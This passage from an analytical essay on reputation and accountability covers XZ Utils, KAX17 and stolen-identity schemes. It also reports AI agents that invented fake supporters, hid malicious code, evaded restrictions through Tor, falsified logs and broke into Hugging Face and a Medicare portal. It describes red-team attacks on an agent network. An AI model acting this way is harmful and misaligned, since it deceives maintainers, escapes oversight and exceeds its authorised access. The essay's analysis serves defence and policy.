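| Stake of 46% of volume | 46 | 4,600 | 18% of fees while the deposit is held |

Probation is the worst option because it burdens a newcomer who joins in good faith far more than an attacker who planned ahead, although it still deters people who cheat on impulse and have no second identity. An entry fee costs everyone the same amount and stops only small thefts.

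Of the three, only the stake grows with the amount a cheat can steal. Splitting a business across several names also does not change the total stake, as long as each name's deposit covers the business done under it. Ten sellers with a volume of 100 each must deposit as much in total as one seller with a volume of 1,000. AgentValve's flow limits similarly tie what a seller can take to what it has already earned or paid.

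A network might want to exempt small sellers from the deposit, since newcomers are the least able to afford it. In the earlier example, a seller with a volume of 20 needed no stake, because the re-entry cost of 10 was as much as it could steal. But if a new name costs only a few cents, that protection is gone. A party with 500 exempt names could steal 10 units under each, or 5,000 in all, without depositing anything. The network could safely offer the exemption once per principal, but only if it knew which names belonged to the same principal.

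## What have patient attackers achieved?

Probations and entry fees do little against an attacker who will do months of honest work before a single theft. One such attacker spent more than two years improving a free program before sabotaging it, and another kept hundreds of servers running for about four years with no visible profit. AI agents have since attempted parts of this approach within days.

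### XZ Utils: two years of honest work

Many Linux systems rely on XZ Utils, a free file-compression program that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, a stranger using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless code change. On 23 February 2024, after sending many more changes, Jia Tan added a hidden backdoor. It would have let the attacker run any command on an affected server without logging in, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which reconstructs the campaign from public messages.

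Jia Tan gained trust by being useful. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches under that name in several projects. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found malicious code in only eight commits (saved changes to a project's code). *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of the legitimate-looking work was still in the program a year later. Any reputation system would have given Jia Tan an excellent score the day before the attack, and that score would have fairly reflected the work so far.

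Messages sent under other names put pressure on Collin. In April 2022, "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's patches were waiting too long, although Collin had already accepted four of them. Over the next two months, Kumar and "Dennis Ens" sent at least six more messages, several calling for a new maintainer. Collin replied that his health limited what he could do and that nobody paid him for the work. Two weeks later, Ens cited Collin's health as a reason to hand the project over. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". By 30 December, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

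Kumar and Ens were probably invented. The journalist Brian Krebs noted that many of the email addresses in the campaign appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in data breaches. If one party ran all the accounts, only one of them needed a good record. The others posed as dissatisfied users, and people don't usually ask how long such users have been around.

These messages turned social enforcement to the attacker's advantage. Communities often criticise members publicly for neglecting a duty, and Collin responded as a conscientious member would, by looking for help. A personhood credential would have stopped one person from playing every part, but not a team with a real human behind each name.

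The backdoor lasted 35 days before it was publicly exposed. Andres Freund, a software engineer, had noticed that logins on some test systems were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported that a login attempt that normally took 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and at first suspected a problem in one Linux distribution's copy, but then found the backdoor. Until then, the sabotaged versions had mostly reached pre-release editions of Linux. Freund had no particular reason to suspect Jia Tan when he began investigating.

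An earlier technical warning had not exposed the backdoor. On 4 March, Linux systems from Red Hat began to show errors that the backdoor had caused. Jia Tan published a supposed fix, then released an improved backdoor. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* calls the fix an effective misdirection. A maintainer's explanation of an error is easy to believe, so Jia Tan's standing probably delayed discovery. Later that month, "Hans Jansen", who had contributed patches in 2023, asked the Debian distribution to adopt the new release, and several unfamiliar names supported him. Debian adopted it two days later and withdrew it the following day, after Freund's private warning.

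The backdoor reached the login program only because another component, systemd, loaded XZ Utils. On 5 March, systemd's developers accepted a change that would have made the backdoor useless by removing this connection. The change was part of an unrelated effort to reduce unnecessary dependencies. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculated that the attacker knew about the change and hurried to act before distributions adopted it. The change supports the view that networks should constrain actions, because it would have protected users from any saboteur of XZ Utils, however well respected.

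### KAX17: hundreds of undeclared relays

Tor is a network that hides who is visiting which website. It sends each user's traffic through three relays, which are servers run mostly by volunteers. Only the entry relay connects directly to the user, and only the exit relay connects directly to the destination. A party that runs both can match the traffic at the two ends, so users' privacy depends on those relays belonging to different parties. Operators who run several relays are supposed to declare them as a family, and Tor's software avoids using two members of one family for the same connection, but this doesn't protect users from operators who leave their relays undeclared.

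The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* describes how nusenu, a pseudonymous researcher and relay operator, noticed a pattern in 2019 among relays that gave no contact information, and eventually traced it back to 2017. The group behind them, which nusenu named KAX17, ran more than 900 relays at its peak, out of 9,000 to 10,000 in the network. At one point, a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through one of the group's relays, a 35% chance of passing through one in the middle, and at most a 5% chance of leaving through one. If the entry and exit figures held at the same time, the group would have controlled both ends of about 0.8% of connections.

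KAX17 ran about a tenth of Tor's relays but held more than a third of the middle positions. Tor sends more traffic through faster relays, so the group's share depended on how much bandwidth it paid for, and it could afford a lot. Like Bitcoin, Tor gives members influence in proportion to a scarce resource. Splitting the bandwidth among 900 relays in more than 50 hosting networks mainly hid that it had one owner.

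The operator didn't have to befriend anyone, because a Tor relay mostly earns its place by running steadily. Tor keeps the barrier to entry low because more relays make the network more robust. The Tor Project, which develops the software, was also slow to recognise the group. In December 2020, its staff saw that dozens of relays would join in the first second of a month and then gradually vanish, but they thought this was a software bug, according to a staff member who signs as gk (*Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, 2022). In September 2021, staff had some relays removed that gave no family or contact details, but similar ones soon replaced them.

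A tip from an anonymous Tor user at the end of October led staff to the rest of the group. In *Recent rejection of relays*, Koppen (2021) announced the removal of about 600 relays on 8 November and thanked both the informant and nusenu. People without verified identities did much of the investigation, and nusenu's lasting pseudonym was enough to make the reports credible, which supports the hopeful view. But ordinary members of Tor cannot expel anyone. The removals depended on Tor's directory authorities, a small set of special relays run mostly by trusted volunteers. They publish the list of relays that Tor uses and can reject one by majority vote.

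It remains unclear what KAX17's operator achieved. According to The Record, nusenu believed the operator was trying to identify Tor users. Nusenu doubted that this was an academic experiment, because the operator had run relays for years, replaced those that were removed and used far more servers than researchers normally do. Koppen said the Tor Project had no evidence that the relays had attacked anyone, though its analysis was unfinished. In September 2024, a journalist claimed that German police had unmasked some Tor users between 2019 and 2021. Nusenu (2024) noted that the period "sounds familiar" but added "maybe, maybe not". The case shows that one party could hold a dangerous position in the network for years, but not that the party exploited it.

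After the removals, Koppen urged operators to publish a valid contact address. In their replies, several objected that they expected spam and harassment, and one asked how hard it would be for a powerful adversary to set up an email address. KAX17 had done so. Some of its early relays listed an address that also appeared on a Tor mailing list, where its owner argued against removing the group's relays. Providing the address took the operator little effort, but it helped nusenu connect the relays with the person defending them.

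### An AI agent that invented supporters

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, found a much faster version of the XZ campaign in its own records. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

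In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers and, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It then arranged more fake endorsements and timed them to look independent, The Record reported, citing AISI's summary of the agent's reasoning. The maintainer refused the code.

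The agent had copied the XZ campaign's use of several accounts to press a request, but not the slower work of earning trust. All its unauthorised activity fell between 25 and 28 July, so none of its accounts had a record of useful work that would give the maintainer reason to trust them. The refusal shows that an alert reviewer can resist a few unknown accounts that agree with one another, but it leaves open what would have happened if a contributor with 500 good patches had made the same request.

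Separately, an alert on 28 July drew AISI's security team to unusual traffic from the agent, which had used Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. This technical check stopped the agent after human judgment had already protected the project. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

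In another run, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. Anyone judging those accounts by their history would have been judging more than one agent under the same name. Unlike the sale of an established name, this required no payment or prior acquaintance.

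The test conditions may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by exceeding the intended limits, although some agents exceeded them even with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The maintainer had to judge the request from the same evidence whatever the agent believed.

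### Borrowed reputations in a network of agents

The XZ Utils attacker built a reputation. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) shows how an attacker without one can get a trusted member to act instead. The researchers attacked an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each working for a human, posted in forums, exchanged private messages and traded. The agents voted on one another's contributions, and a low score restricted access to some tools. By the time of the test, the agents had weeks of history and established reputations.

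In one attack, the researchers persuaded a single agent to post a false warning that another was behaving suspiciously. They nudged a few others to support the post, then left the discussion alone. It grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. The first accuser wrote 108 (36%), and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Some of them invented evidence, such as a claim that the accused had been probing for access permissions. One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

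Limiting everyone to one name would not have prevented this. The accusers were established members acting for real principals, and the attacker never posted. The first accuser's principal hadn't written or approved the warning, so penalizing that principal would have punished another victim. Attribution in the enforcement loop can fail even when the community knows who posted each message, because it doesn't know who caused the message.

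Another attack did use false members. The researchers registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three contacted each target about an invented audit, and each named the other two as able to confirm it. Many of the targeted agents complied. One received the three messages within eight seconds and replied with a list of five agents it had been talking to privately, along with summaries of the conversations. Another let the attacker add text to its instructions. These agents sensibly asked for confirmation, but they asked the accounts the attacker had recommended.

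Identity infrastructure could have revealed that all three auditors belonged to one principal, but some agents resisted without knowing this. One replied that "a chorus is not a credential", which is a good rule for an agent that cannot check whether its informants are independent.

Other tests exploited the agents' readiness to help. In one, an intermediary agreed to collect information from another agent and rewrote the attacker's request in its own friendly words. It obtained a medical schedule and other personal details, and the messages the target saw contained no trace of the attacker. In another, a single message passed through six agents, each of which disclosed private data and forwarded the message. It circulated for more than 12 minutes and triggered over 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals had to pay for.

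A few agents also began to post warnings about suspicious messages without being told to, and one wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post. Other agents later echoed its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is some of the best evidence that AI agents can spread a protective norm among themselves. But the warnings and the false accusation both spread because agents repeated what trusted peers had posted. Microsoft Research gives case studies but no success rates, so we cannot tell which kind of message spreads more reliably.

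### What a patient attacker could seek

A good reputation is usually a means to something else. The cases above suggest five aims, for which the evidence differs a good deal.

| Aim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A privileged role | Observed | Jia Tan could change the code and publish releases |
| Manufactured agreement | Observed, and shown in tests | Probable fake users in the XZ campaign; fake supporters in AISI's runs; false auditors on Microsoft's platform |
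| Sanctions against honest members | Shown in tests; a mild form observed | The pile-on at Microsoft; public criticism of Collin |
| Control of the enforcers | Observed in part, and shown in tests | Jia Tan's influence over bug testing; captured verification at Microsoft |
| General distrust | Forecast as a deliberate aim; observed as a side effect | Stricter review after XZ |

A privileged role is valuable because its holder no longer needs approval for each act and may also gain control over the people and tools that detect abuse. In March 2023, Jia Tan had the results of an automated testing service that Google runs for open-source projects sent to an address the attacker controlled. A few months later, Jia Tan switched off part of that testing and gave a plausible technical reason. KAX17's operator got less far and is known only to have argued against removals on a mailing list. An attacker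 who controlled a majority of Tor's directory authorities could protect its own relays and expel honest ones, but no published account describes an attempt to do this.

Sanctions against honest members can help an attacker by removing an obstacle, such as a careful reviewer, and by making others reluctant to object. The downvotes for the agent that criticised the pile-on are a small example of the second effect. Outside tests, the closest case is the criticism of Collin, which aimed to make him share control of the project, not to expel him.

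General distrust is an unusual result because an attacker can cause it by getting caught. At an industry meeting described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025), one participant said their organisation trusted no commits because any of them could be malicious, and others agreed. This may be a good policy, since eight bad commits arrived among hundreds of good ones. But somebody has to do the extra checking, and honest newcomers have to wait for it, much as they pay dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. At a government meeting four months later, described in *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), participants emphasised finding out who develops software and how far to trust them. The two responses resemble the third and fourth views about agent networks, and organisations could reasonably adopt both.

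Nothing suggests that XZ's attacker wanted to spread distrust, but forecasts about AI include much broader effects on what people believe. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of cooperating agents that imitate human social behaviour could manipulate beliefs across a whole population. They add that the outcome "is not predetermined". Later tests by AISI and Microsoft Research show some parts of this working on a small scale, including false supporters who seem independent. The tests provide little evidence about whether a swarm could change the opinions of millions of people, who also have friends, newspapers and their own experience to rely on. If people came to suspect that most strangers online belonged to a swarm, they might stop believing honest strangers too, which might be what an attacker wants.

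### The attempts that nobody recorded

These cases don't show whether communities eventually catch patient attackers, because investigators can describe an infiltration only after somebody has found it. Failed attempts are also missing, because a maintainer who ignores a pushy stranger has little to report.

We can't tell how often social enforcement fails from the number of published cases alone. In one hypothetical history, 200 attackers try to infiltrate software projects. Maintainers turn away 198 of them, and investigators later expose the two who got in. In another, only 20 attackers try, but ten get in, and investigators expose two while the other eight still hold their positions. Both histories leave two published cases, but the failure rate is 1% in the first and 50% in the second.

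The known cases probably also overrepresent attackers who made mistakes. XZ's backdoor slowed logins by half a second, and KAX17's relays arrived together at midnight. A better-built backdoor, or relays that joined on random days, might have stayed hidden longer. When *Beneath the Mask* appeared in August 2025, nobody had yet tried to search other projects automatically for contributors who behaved like Jia Tan. Such a search would help, although *Wolves in the Repository* warns that enthusiastic honest contributors can look much like attackers.

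AISI's test is less affected by this problem because AISI recorded every run, including the uneventful ones. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Some later agents reused what earlier ones left behind, so the runs were not independent, and the rates might be quite different in another setting. AISI is also auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

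### What AI does to the cost of patience

Jia Tan's patient approach took a great deal of skilled labour. If each of the 500 patches took four hours, the total would be 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, which would cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. If an AI agent could produce an acceptable patch for $5, the same record would cost $2,500. The original budget would then pay for 80 such contributors, each in a different project, because creating the extra identities would cost very little.

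Running many contributors helps an attacker more than the saving on each. If each campaign has a 2% chance of reaching a privileged role undetected, the chance that at least one of 80 independent campaigns succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. Real campaigns would not be entirely independent. Agents built on the same model may share habits, and the discovery of one could lead investigators to the others, as the tip about KAX17 did. The attacker could run all 80 campaigns at the same time but would still have to wait. Jia Tan needed 14 months to gain direct access to the code, and an agent that writes patches faster cannot make a cautious maintainer trust it sooner.

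Cheap labour also makes good work weaker evidence of good intentions. A year of good patches used to be fairly strong evidence that a contributor cared about a project, because few people would spend a year on a pretence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 long-term contributors is an attacker. If the number of attackers grows 80-fold while the number of honest contributors stays the same, the proportion becomes about 1 in 13. Maintainers would then have good reason to trust each contributor less, even if every patch they had seen was excellent.

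The same applies to any network that asks newcomers to prove themselves through useful work, including the translation market. Requirements that take money or equipment change much less. A language model does not reduce the size of a stake or make it cheaper to rent the hundreds of fast servers that KAX17 needed.

None of these four cases shows an AI agent behaving well for months to prepare a betrayal. AISI's agent acted over a few days, and Microsoft's researchers planned their attacks themselves. The estimate for 80 contributors therefore combines a human precedent with abilities that agents have so far shown only over shorter periods.

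Defenders can also use cheap AI labour. The XZ campaign succeeded partly because one unpaid maintainer was overworked, and participants in *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* discussed ways to support such maintainers. An AI reviewer could examine every change, including those from trusted colleagues, without getting tired or feeling guilty about the delay. Attackers would then try to influence the reviewer. An agent in AISI's test has already hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to find and follow them.

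## Does a verified identity lead to someone who can be punished?

Nobody has publicly identified the person or group behind Jia Tan, so nobody has been punished for the XZ backdoor. Supporters of identity infrastructure want to prevent this outcome. But punishing a member requires more than knowing who they are, and the other requirements can be harder to meet.

### The accountability chain

A sanction reaches the right party only if someone notices the act, someone ties it to a member, and someone ties that member to a principal. The principal must also be within reach of a court, a regulator or a community, and have something to lose.

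If each of the four links holds 80% of the time, the whole chain holds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). For a principal deciding whether to cheat, a penalty of 100 then amounts to an expected penalty of only 41, and deterring a gain of 50 takes a penalty of about 122.

The chain can never be more reliable than its weakest link, which limits what better identity can add.

| Act noticed | Tied to a member | Tied to a principal | Principal reached and penalised | Whole chain |
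|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 64% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 8% |

Identity infrastructure affects the two middle links. Perfecting both helps a lot if victims notice most offences, but hardly at all if they notice one in ten.

Multiplying the links' probabilities assumes that the links fail independently, and they probably don't. Suppose half of all offenders are careless, so every link holds for them, and half are careful, so each link holds 60% of the time. Each link still holds 80% of the time on average, but the whole chain now holds 56% of the time instead of 41%. For careful offenders, it holds only 13% of the time.

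### Two breaches by OpenAI's agents

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into the systems of other organisations. In June, one opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, others attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how an automated scorer was grading their test.

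| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July | 11 September, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI connected its agents to the breach | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack with its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company did not know which model powered the system. The company also did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

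According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents got in using the login credentials of real Hugging Face users, which they had found exposed on the internet. Even if Hugging Face had verified every user's identity, the account records would have linked some of the first steps of the attack to people who had nothing to do with it.

Investigators made the connection by comparing records. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking the company's systems. The next day, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account at a third company, so they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

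This took nine days from the start of the attack, and luck helped, because the activity that set off the alert had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have followed the server's name to OpenAI anyway, but only because the agents had not hidden that connection. Confirming the match also required a principal willing to search its own files and share the results.

Every agent belonged to OpenAI, so investigators did not have to establish which agent had done what. Doing so would have been difficult, because many agents shared one login to the server they used as a message board. They had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. If the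 agents under investigation had belonged to several principals, mistakes about which agent had done what could have put the blame on the wrong principal.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff who investigated traced it to a test and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. So a person can notice an act, and even attribute it correctly, while no one who could impose a consequence hears about it.

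### A breach that only its author noticed

In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute, then broke into the portal run by the agency Services Australia. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

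OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing past training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). It told Services Australia 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its security team documented it. The message went to an address for tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message.

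Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A registry of agents would not have changed this, because Services Australia had no incident to look up. The principal supplied the first three links itself, and a principal with worse intentions would have supplied none.

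### What the company lost

OpenAI was about as easy to find and punish as a principal can be, because it had a known address, large revenues and governments whose goodwill it wanted. It did suffer consequences. It stopped all training and use of the model that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for similar incidents and had notified over 100 organisations. Kwon flew to Sydney to apologise to a parliamentary inquiry, although Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear.

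Legal penalties were much less certain. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, but its chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an official Australian inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI. By November it seemed they could not. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a summary of other outlets' reports, said that nobody expected OpenAI to face consequences.

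Nobody at OpenAI appears to have meant the agent to break in, and criminal law usually punishes people for what they intended or knowingly risked. Australian officials have therefore suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from behaving harmfully. Participants in a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) wanted the law to settle in advance who is responsible for each stage of an agent's life, for instance through strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Either rule would make it easier to punish a company or person once they have been identified. But platforms that bear the liability will restrict what agents can do, and customers who bear it will be slow to use them.

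Harsher penalties can weaken the first link if they discourage companies from reporting their own breaches. Suppose outsiders would discover a concealed breach 5% of the time, and the fine for a reported breach is $1 million. A company that cares only about fines will stay silent unless the fine for a concealed breach is above $20 million. Australia plans to set reporting deadlines, and the Head Topics summary says companies that meet them can expect some protection from penalties. That is sensible, but when discovery is unlikely, the fine for a concealed breach has to be much larger than the fine for a reported one.

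Fortune (2026) noted in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers also publish regular reports on how their models behave in use, including attempts to escape. All such reporting depends on the developer finding the incident and describing it honestly.

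### Identities that belong to someone else

North Korea has many citizens work remotely for foreign companies under other people's names, and their wages help fund its government. In July 2025, a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, to 102 months in prison for helping one group of these workers. According to the US Justice Department, the group used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 US companies and generated more than $17 million. Chapman kept the employers' laptops in her home so the workers abroad seemed to be logging in from the United States.

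An employer who checked one of these names would have found a real American. If the worker then stole data, the record would have led to that American, who was a victim of identity theft. Tax authorities did receive false wage reports under the victims' names. The first three links can therefore all appear to hold and still lead to an innocent person, which is worse than an anonymous account that doesn't point to anyone.

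Other people lend their identities willingly. In November 2025, the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from three American men who had let overseas IT workers use theirs. The workers collected about $1.28 million in salaries from US companies. The three men received at least $59,000 between them, and one of them got about $3,450.

Personhood credentials have the same weakness. An iris scan can establish that a person has enrolled only once, but it doesn't show who uses the credential afterward. If people will lend theirs for 50 units each, an attacker can control 1,000 "unique humans" for 50,000 units. When the network bans one of them, the ban falls on a lender who may never have wanted to use the network. The issuer could demand a new scan at random times, which would force the attacker to keep paying its lenders, but honest holders would have to put up with the scans too.

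Courts did reach Chapman and the three lenders, which has some value because helpers who risk prison will demand more money or refuse. But using a helper who can be caught also allows the principal to stay hidden, and the principal can recruit another if that one is caught.

### Principals beyond a court's reach

Sometimes investigators know who the offenders are. In December 2024, the Justice Department charged 14 North Koreans over a similar scheme, which it said had earned at least $88 million in about six years. They worked for North Korean-controlled companies in China and Russia. The indictment names them, but North Korea has no reason to hand over people who were earning money for it.

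Other penalties depend on what a state still has to lose. A government that wants trade and investment may restrain its hackers once others can prove what they did. North Korea is already under heavy sanctions, so exposing another of its schemes does it little further harm. Identification is more useful against states that have something to lose, but those states often cause fewer problems.

### Agents without a principal

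Hadfield and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI system with no human principal might run itself on poorly monitored computers. An essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional describes such agents as inevitable and calls them "self-sovereign", a term borrowed from the AI safety researcher Dawn Song. They would pay for their own computing and could move between providers. By contrast, the model behind the agents that attacked Hugging Face stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so somebody could have cut the power as a last resort.

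The essay's prediction rests on reasoning about incentives, since an agent pursuing a long-term goal has reason to protect its access to money and computers. Its author also reports meeting people who intend to release such agents on purpose. Neither point is evidence that a self-sustaining agent already exists. Anyone who deliberately released one would be a principal in the ordinary sense, at least for as long as the agent could be traced to them.

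One proposal is to give these agents permanent identifiers, so that others could refuse to deal with the criminal ones and freeze their assets. This might work even on agents that don't mind being punished, because language models are expensive to run, and an agent that can't receive payments or rent computers soon stops. An agent could still get around the freeze if somebody were willing to rent it computers in exchange for cryptocurrency.

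A more speculative idea in the essay is to blacklist every self-sovereign agent built on the same model if enough of them commit crimes. This would give AI systems that help develop their successors a reason to make those successors law-abiding. But it would penalise agents that had done nothing wrong, and it assumes that the systems care what happens to their successors.

### Identity as a cost

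Supporters can reasonably reply that verified identity doesn't have to deter everyone to be useful. It can make each attempt more expensive, connect later offences to earlier ones, and let a network keep offenders out.

Exclusion is the easiest of these to secure, because it needs only the first two links and a name that is hard to replace. Suppose a member gains 50 units from each theft, and the network notices 80% of thefts and ties 80% of those to the right member. It then catches 64% of thefts, so a member commits about 1.6 on average before being expelled, and gains 78 units. If a new identity costs more than that, repeated theft doesn't pay, even if no court finds the thief. If the network notices only 10% of thefts, the member commits 12.5 on average and gains 625 units, so a new identity would have to cost eight times as much.

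Links between records can help even when the identity is false. In Chapman's case, 68 identities were used at 309 companies, an average of more than four employers each. A service that told employers how many other full-time jobs a person held would have raised suspicion without identifying the actual worker. So would a check for laptops from many companies connecting from one house. Both checks require somebody to monitor where people work and live, and a person with two honest part-time jobs might have to explain them.

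None of this does much to prevent a single large theft. The translator who diverts 100,000 units needs only one identity and expects to lose it. Borrowing one at the prices the three lenders accepted would be a minor expense.

### Testing each link

Nobody has published measurements of the whole chain for AI agents, but some of the data should already exist. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and someone could ask each one whether it had noticed anything before OpenAI got in touch. If five out of 100 had, the first link, noticing the breach, would succeed about 5% of the time for breaches of this kind, and extra money would be better spent on something other than identity. Identity would deserve much more attention if 70 had noticed.

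Auditors could test the later links by planting offences in a working agent market, with the operator's consent and a fund to repay any losses. They would know who was behind each offence and record how far along the chain investigators got. About 100 planted offences would be enough to estimate the chain's overall reliability to within ten percentage points. The auditors should report separately on principals who cooperate, principals who use borrowed identities and principals abroad, because an average over all three would mostly reflect how many of each they included.

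Researchers could track the price of a borrowed identity. If it rises after a market introduces registration, the checks are probably raising attackers' costs. Researchers could also compare fraud losses in markets that adopt registration at different times. They would have to include markets that never adopt it, because if fraud fell in the registered markets and rose by the same amount elsewhere, registration would only have moved the offenders.
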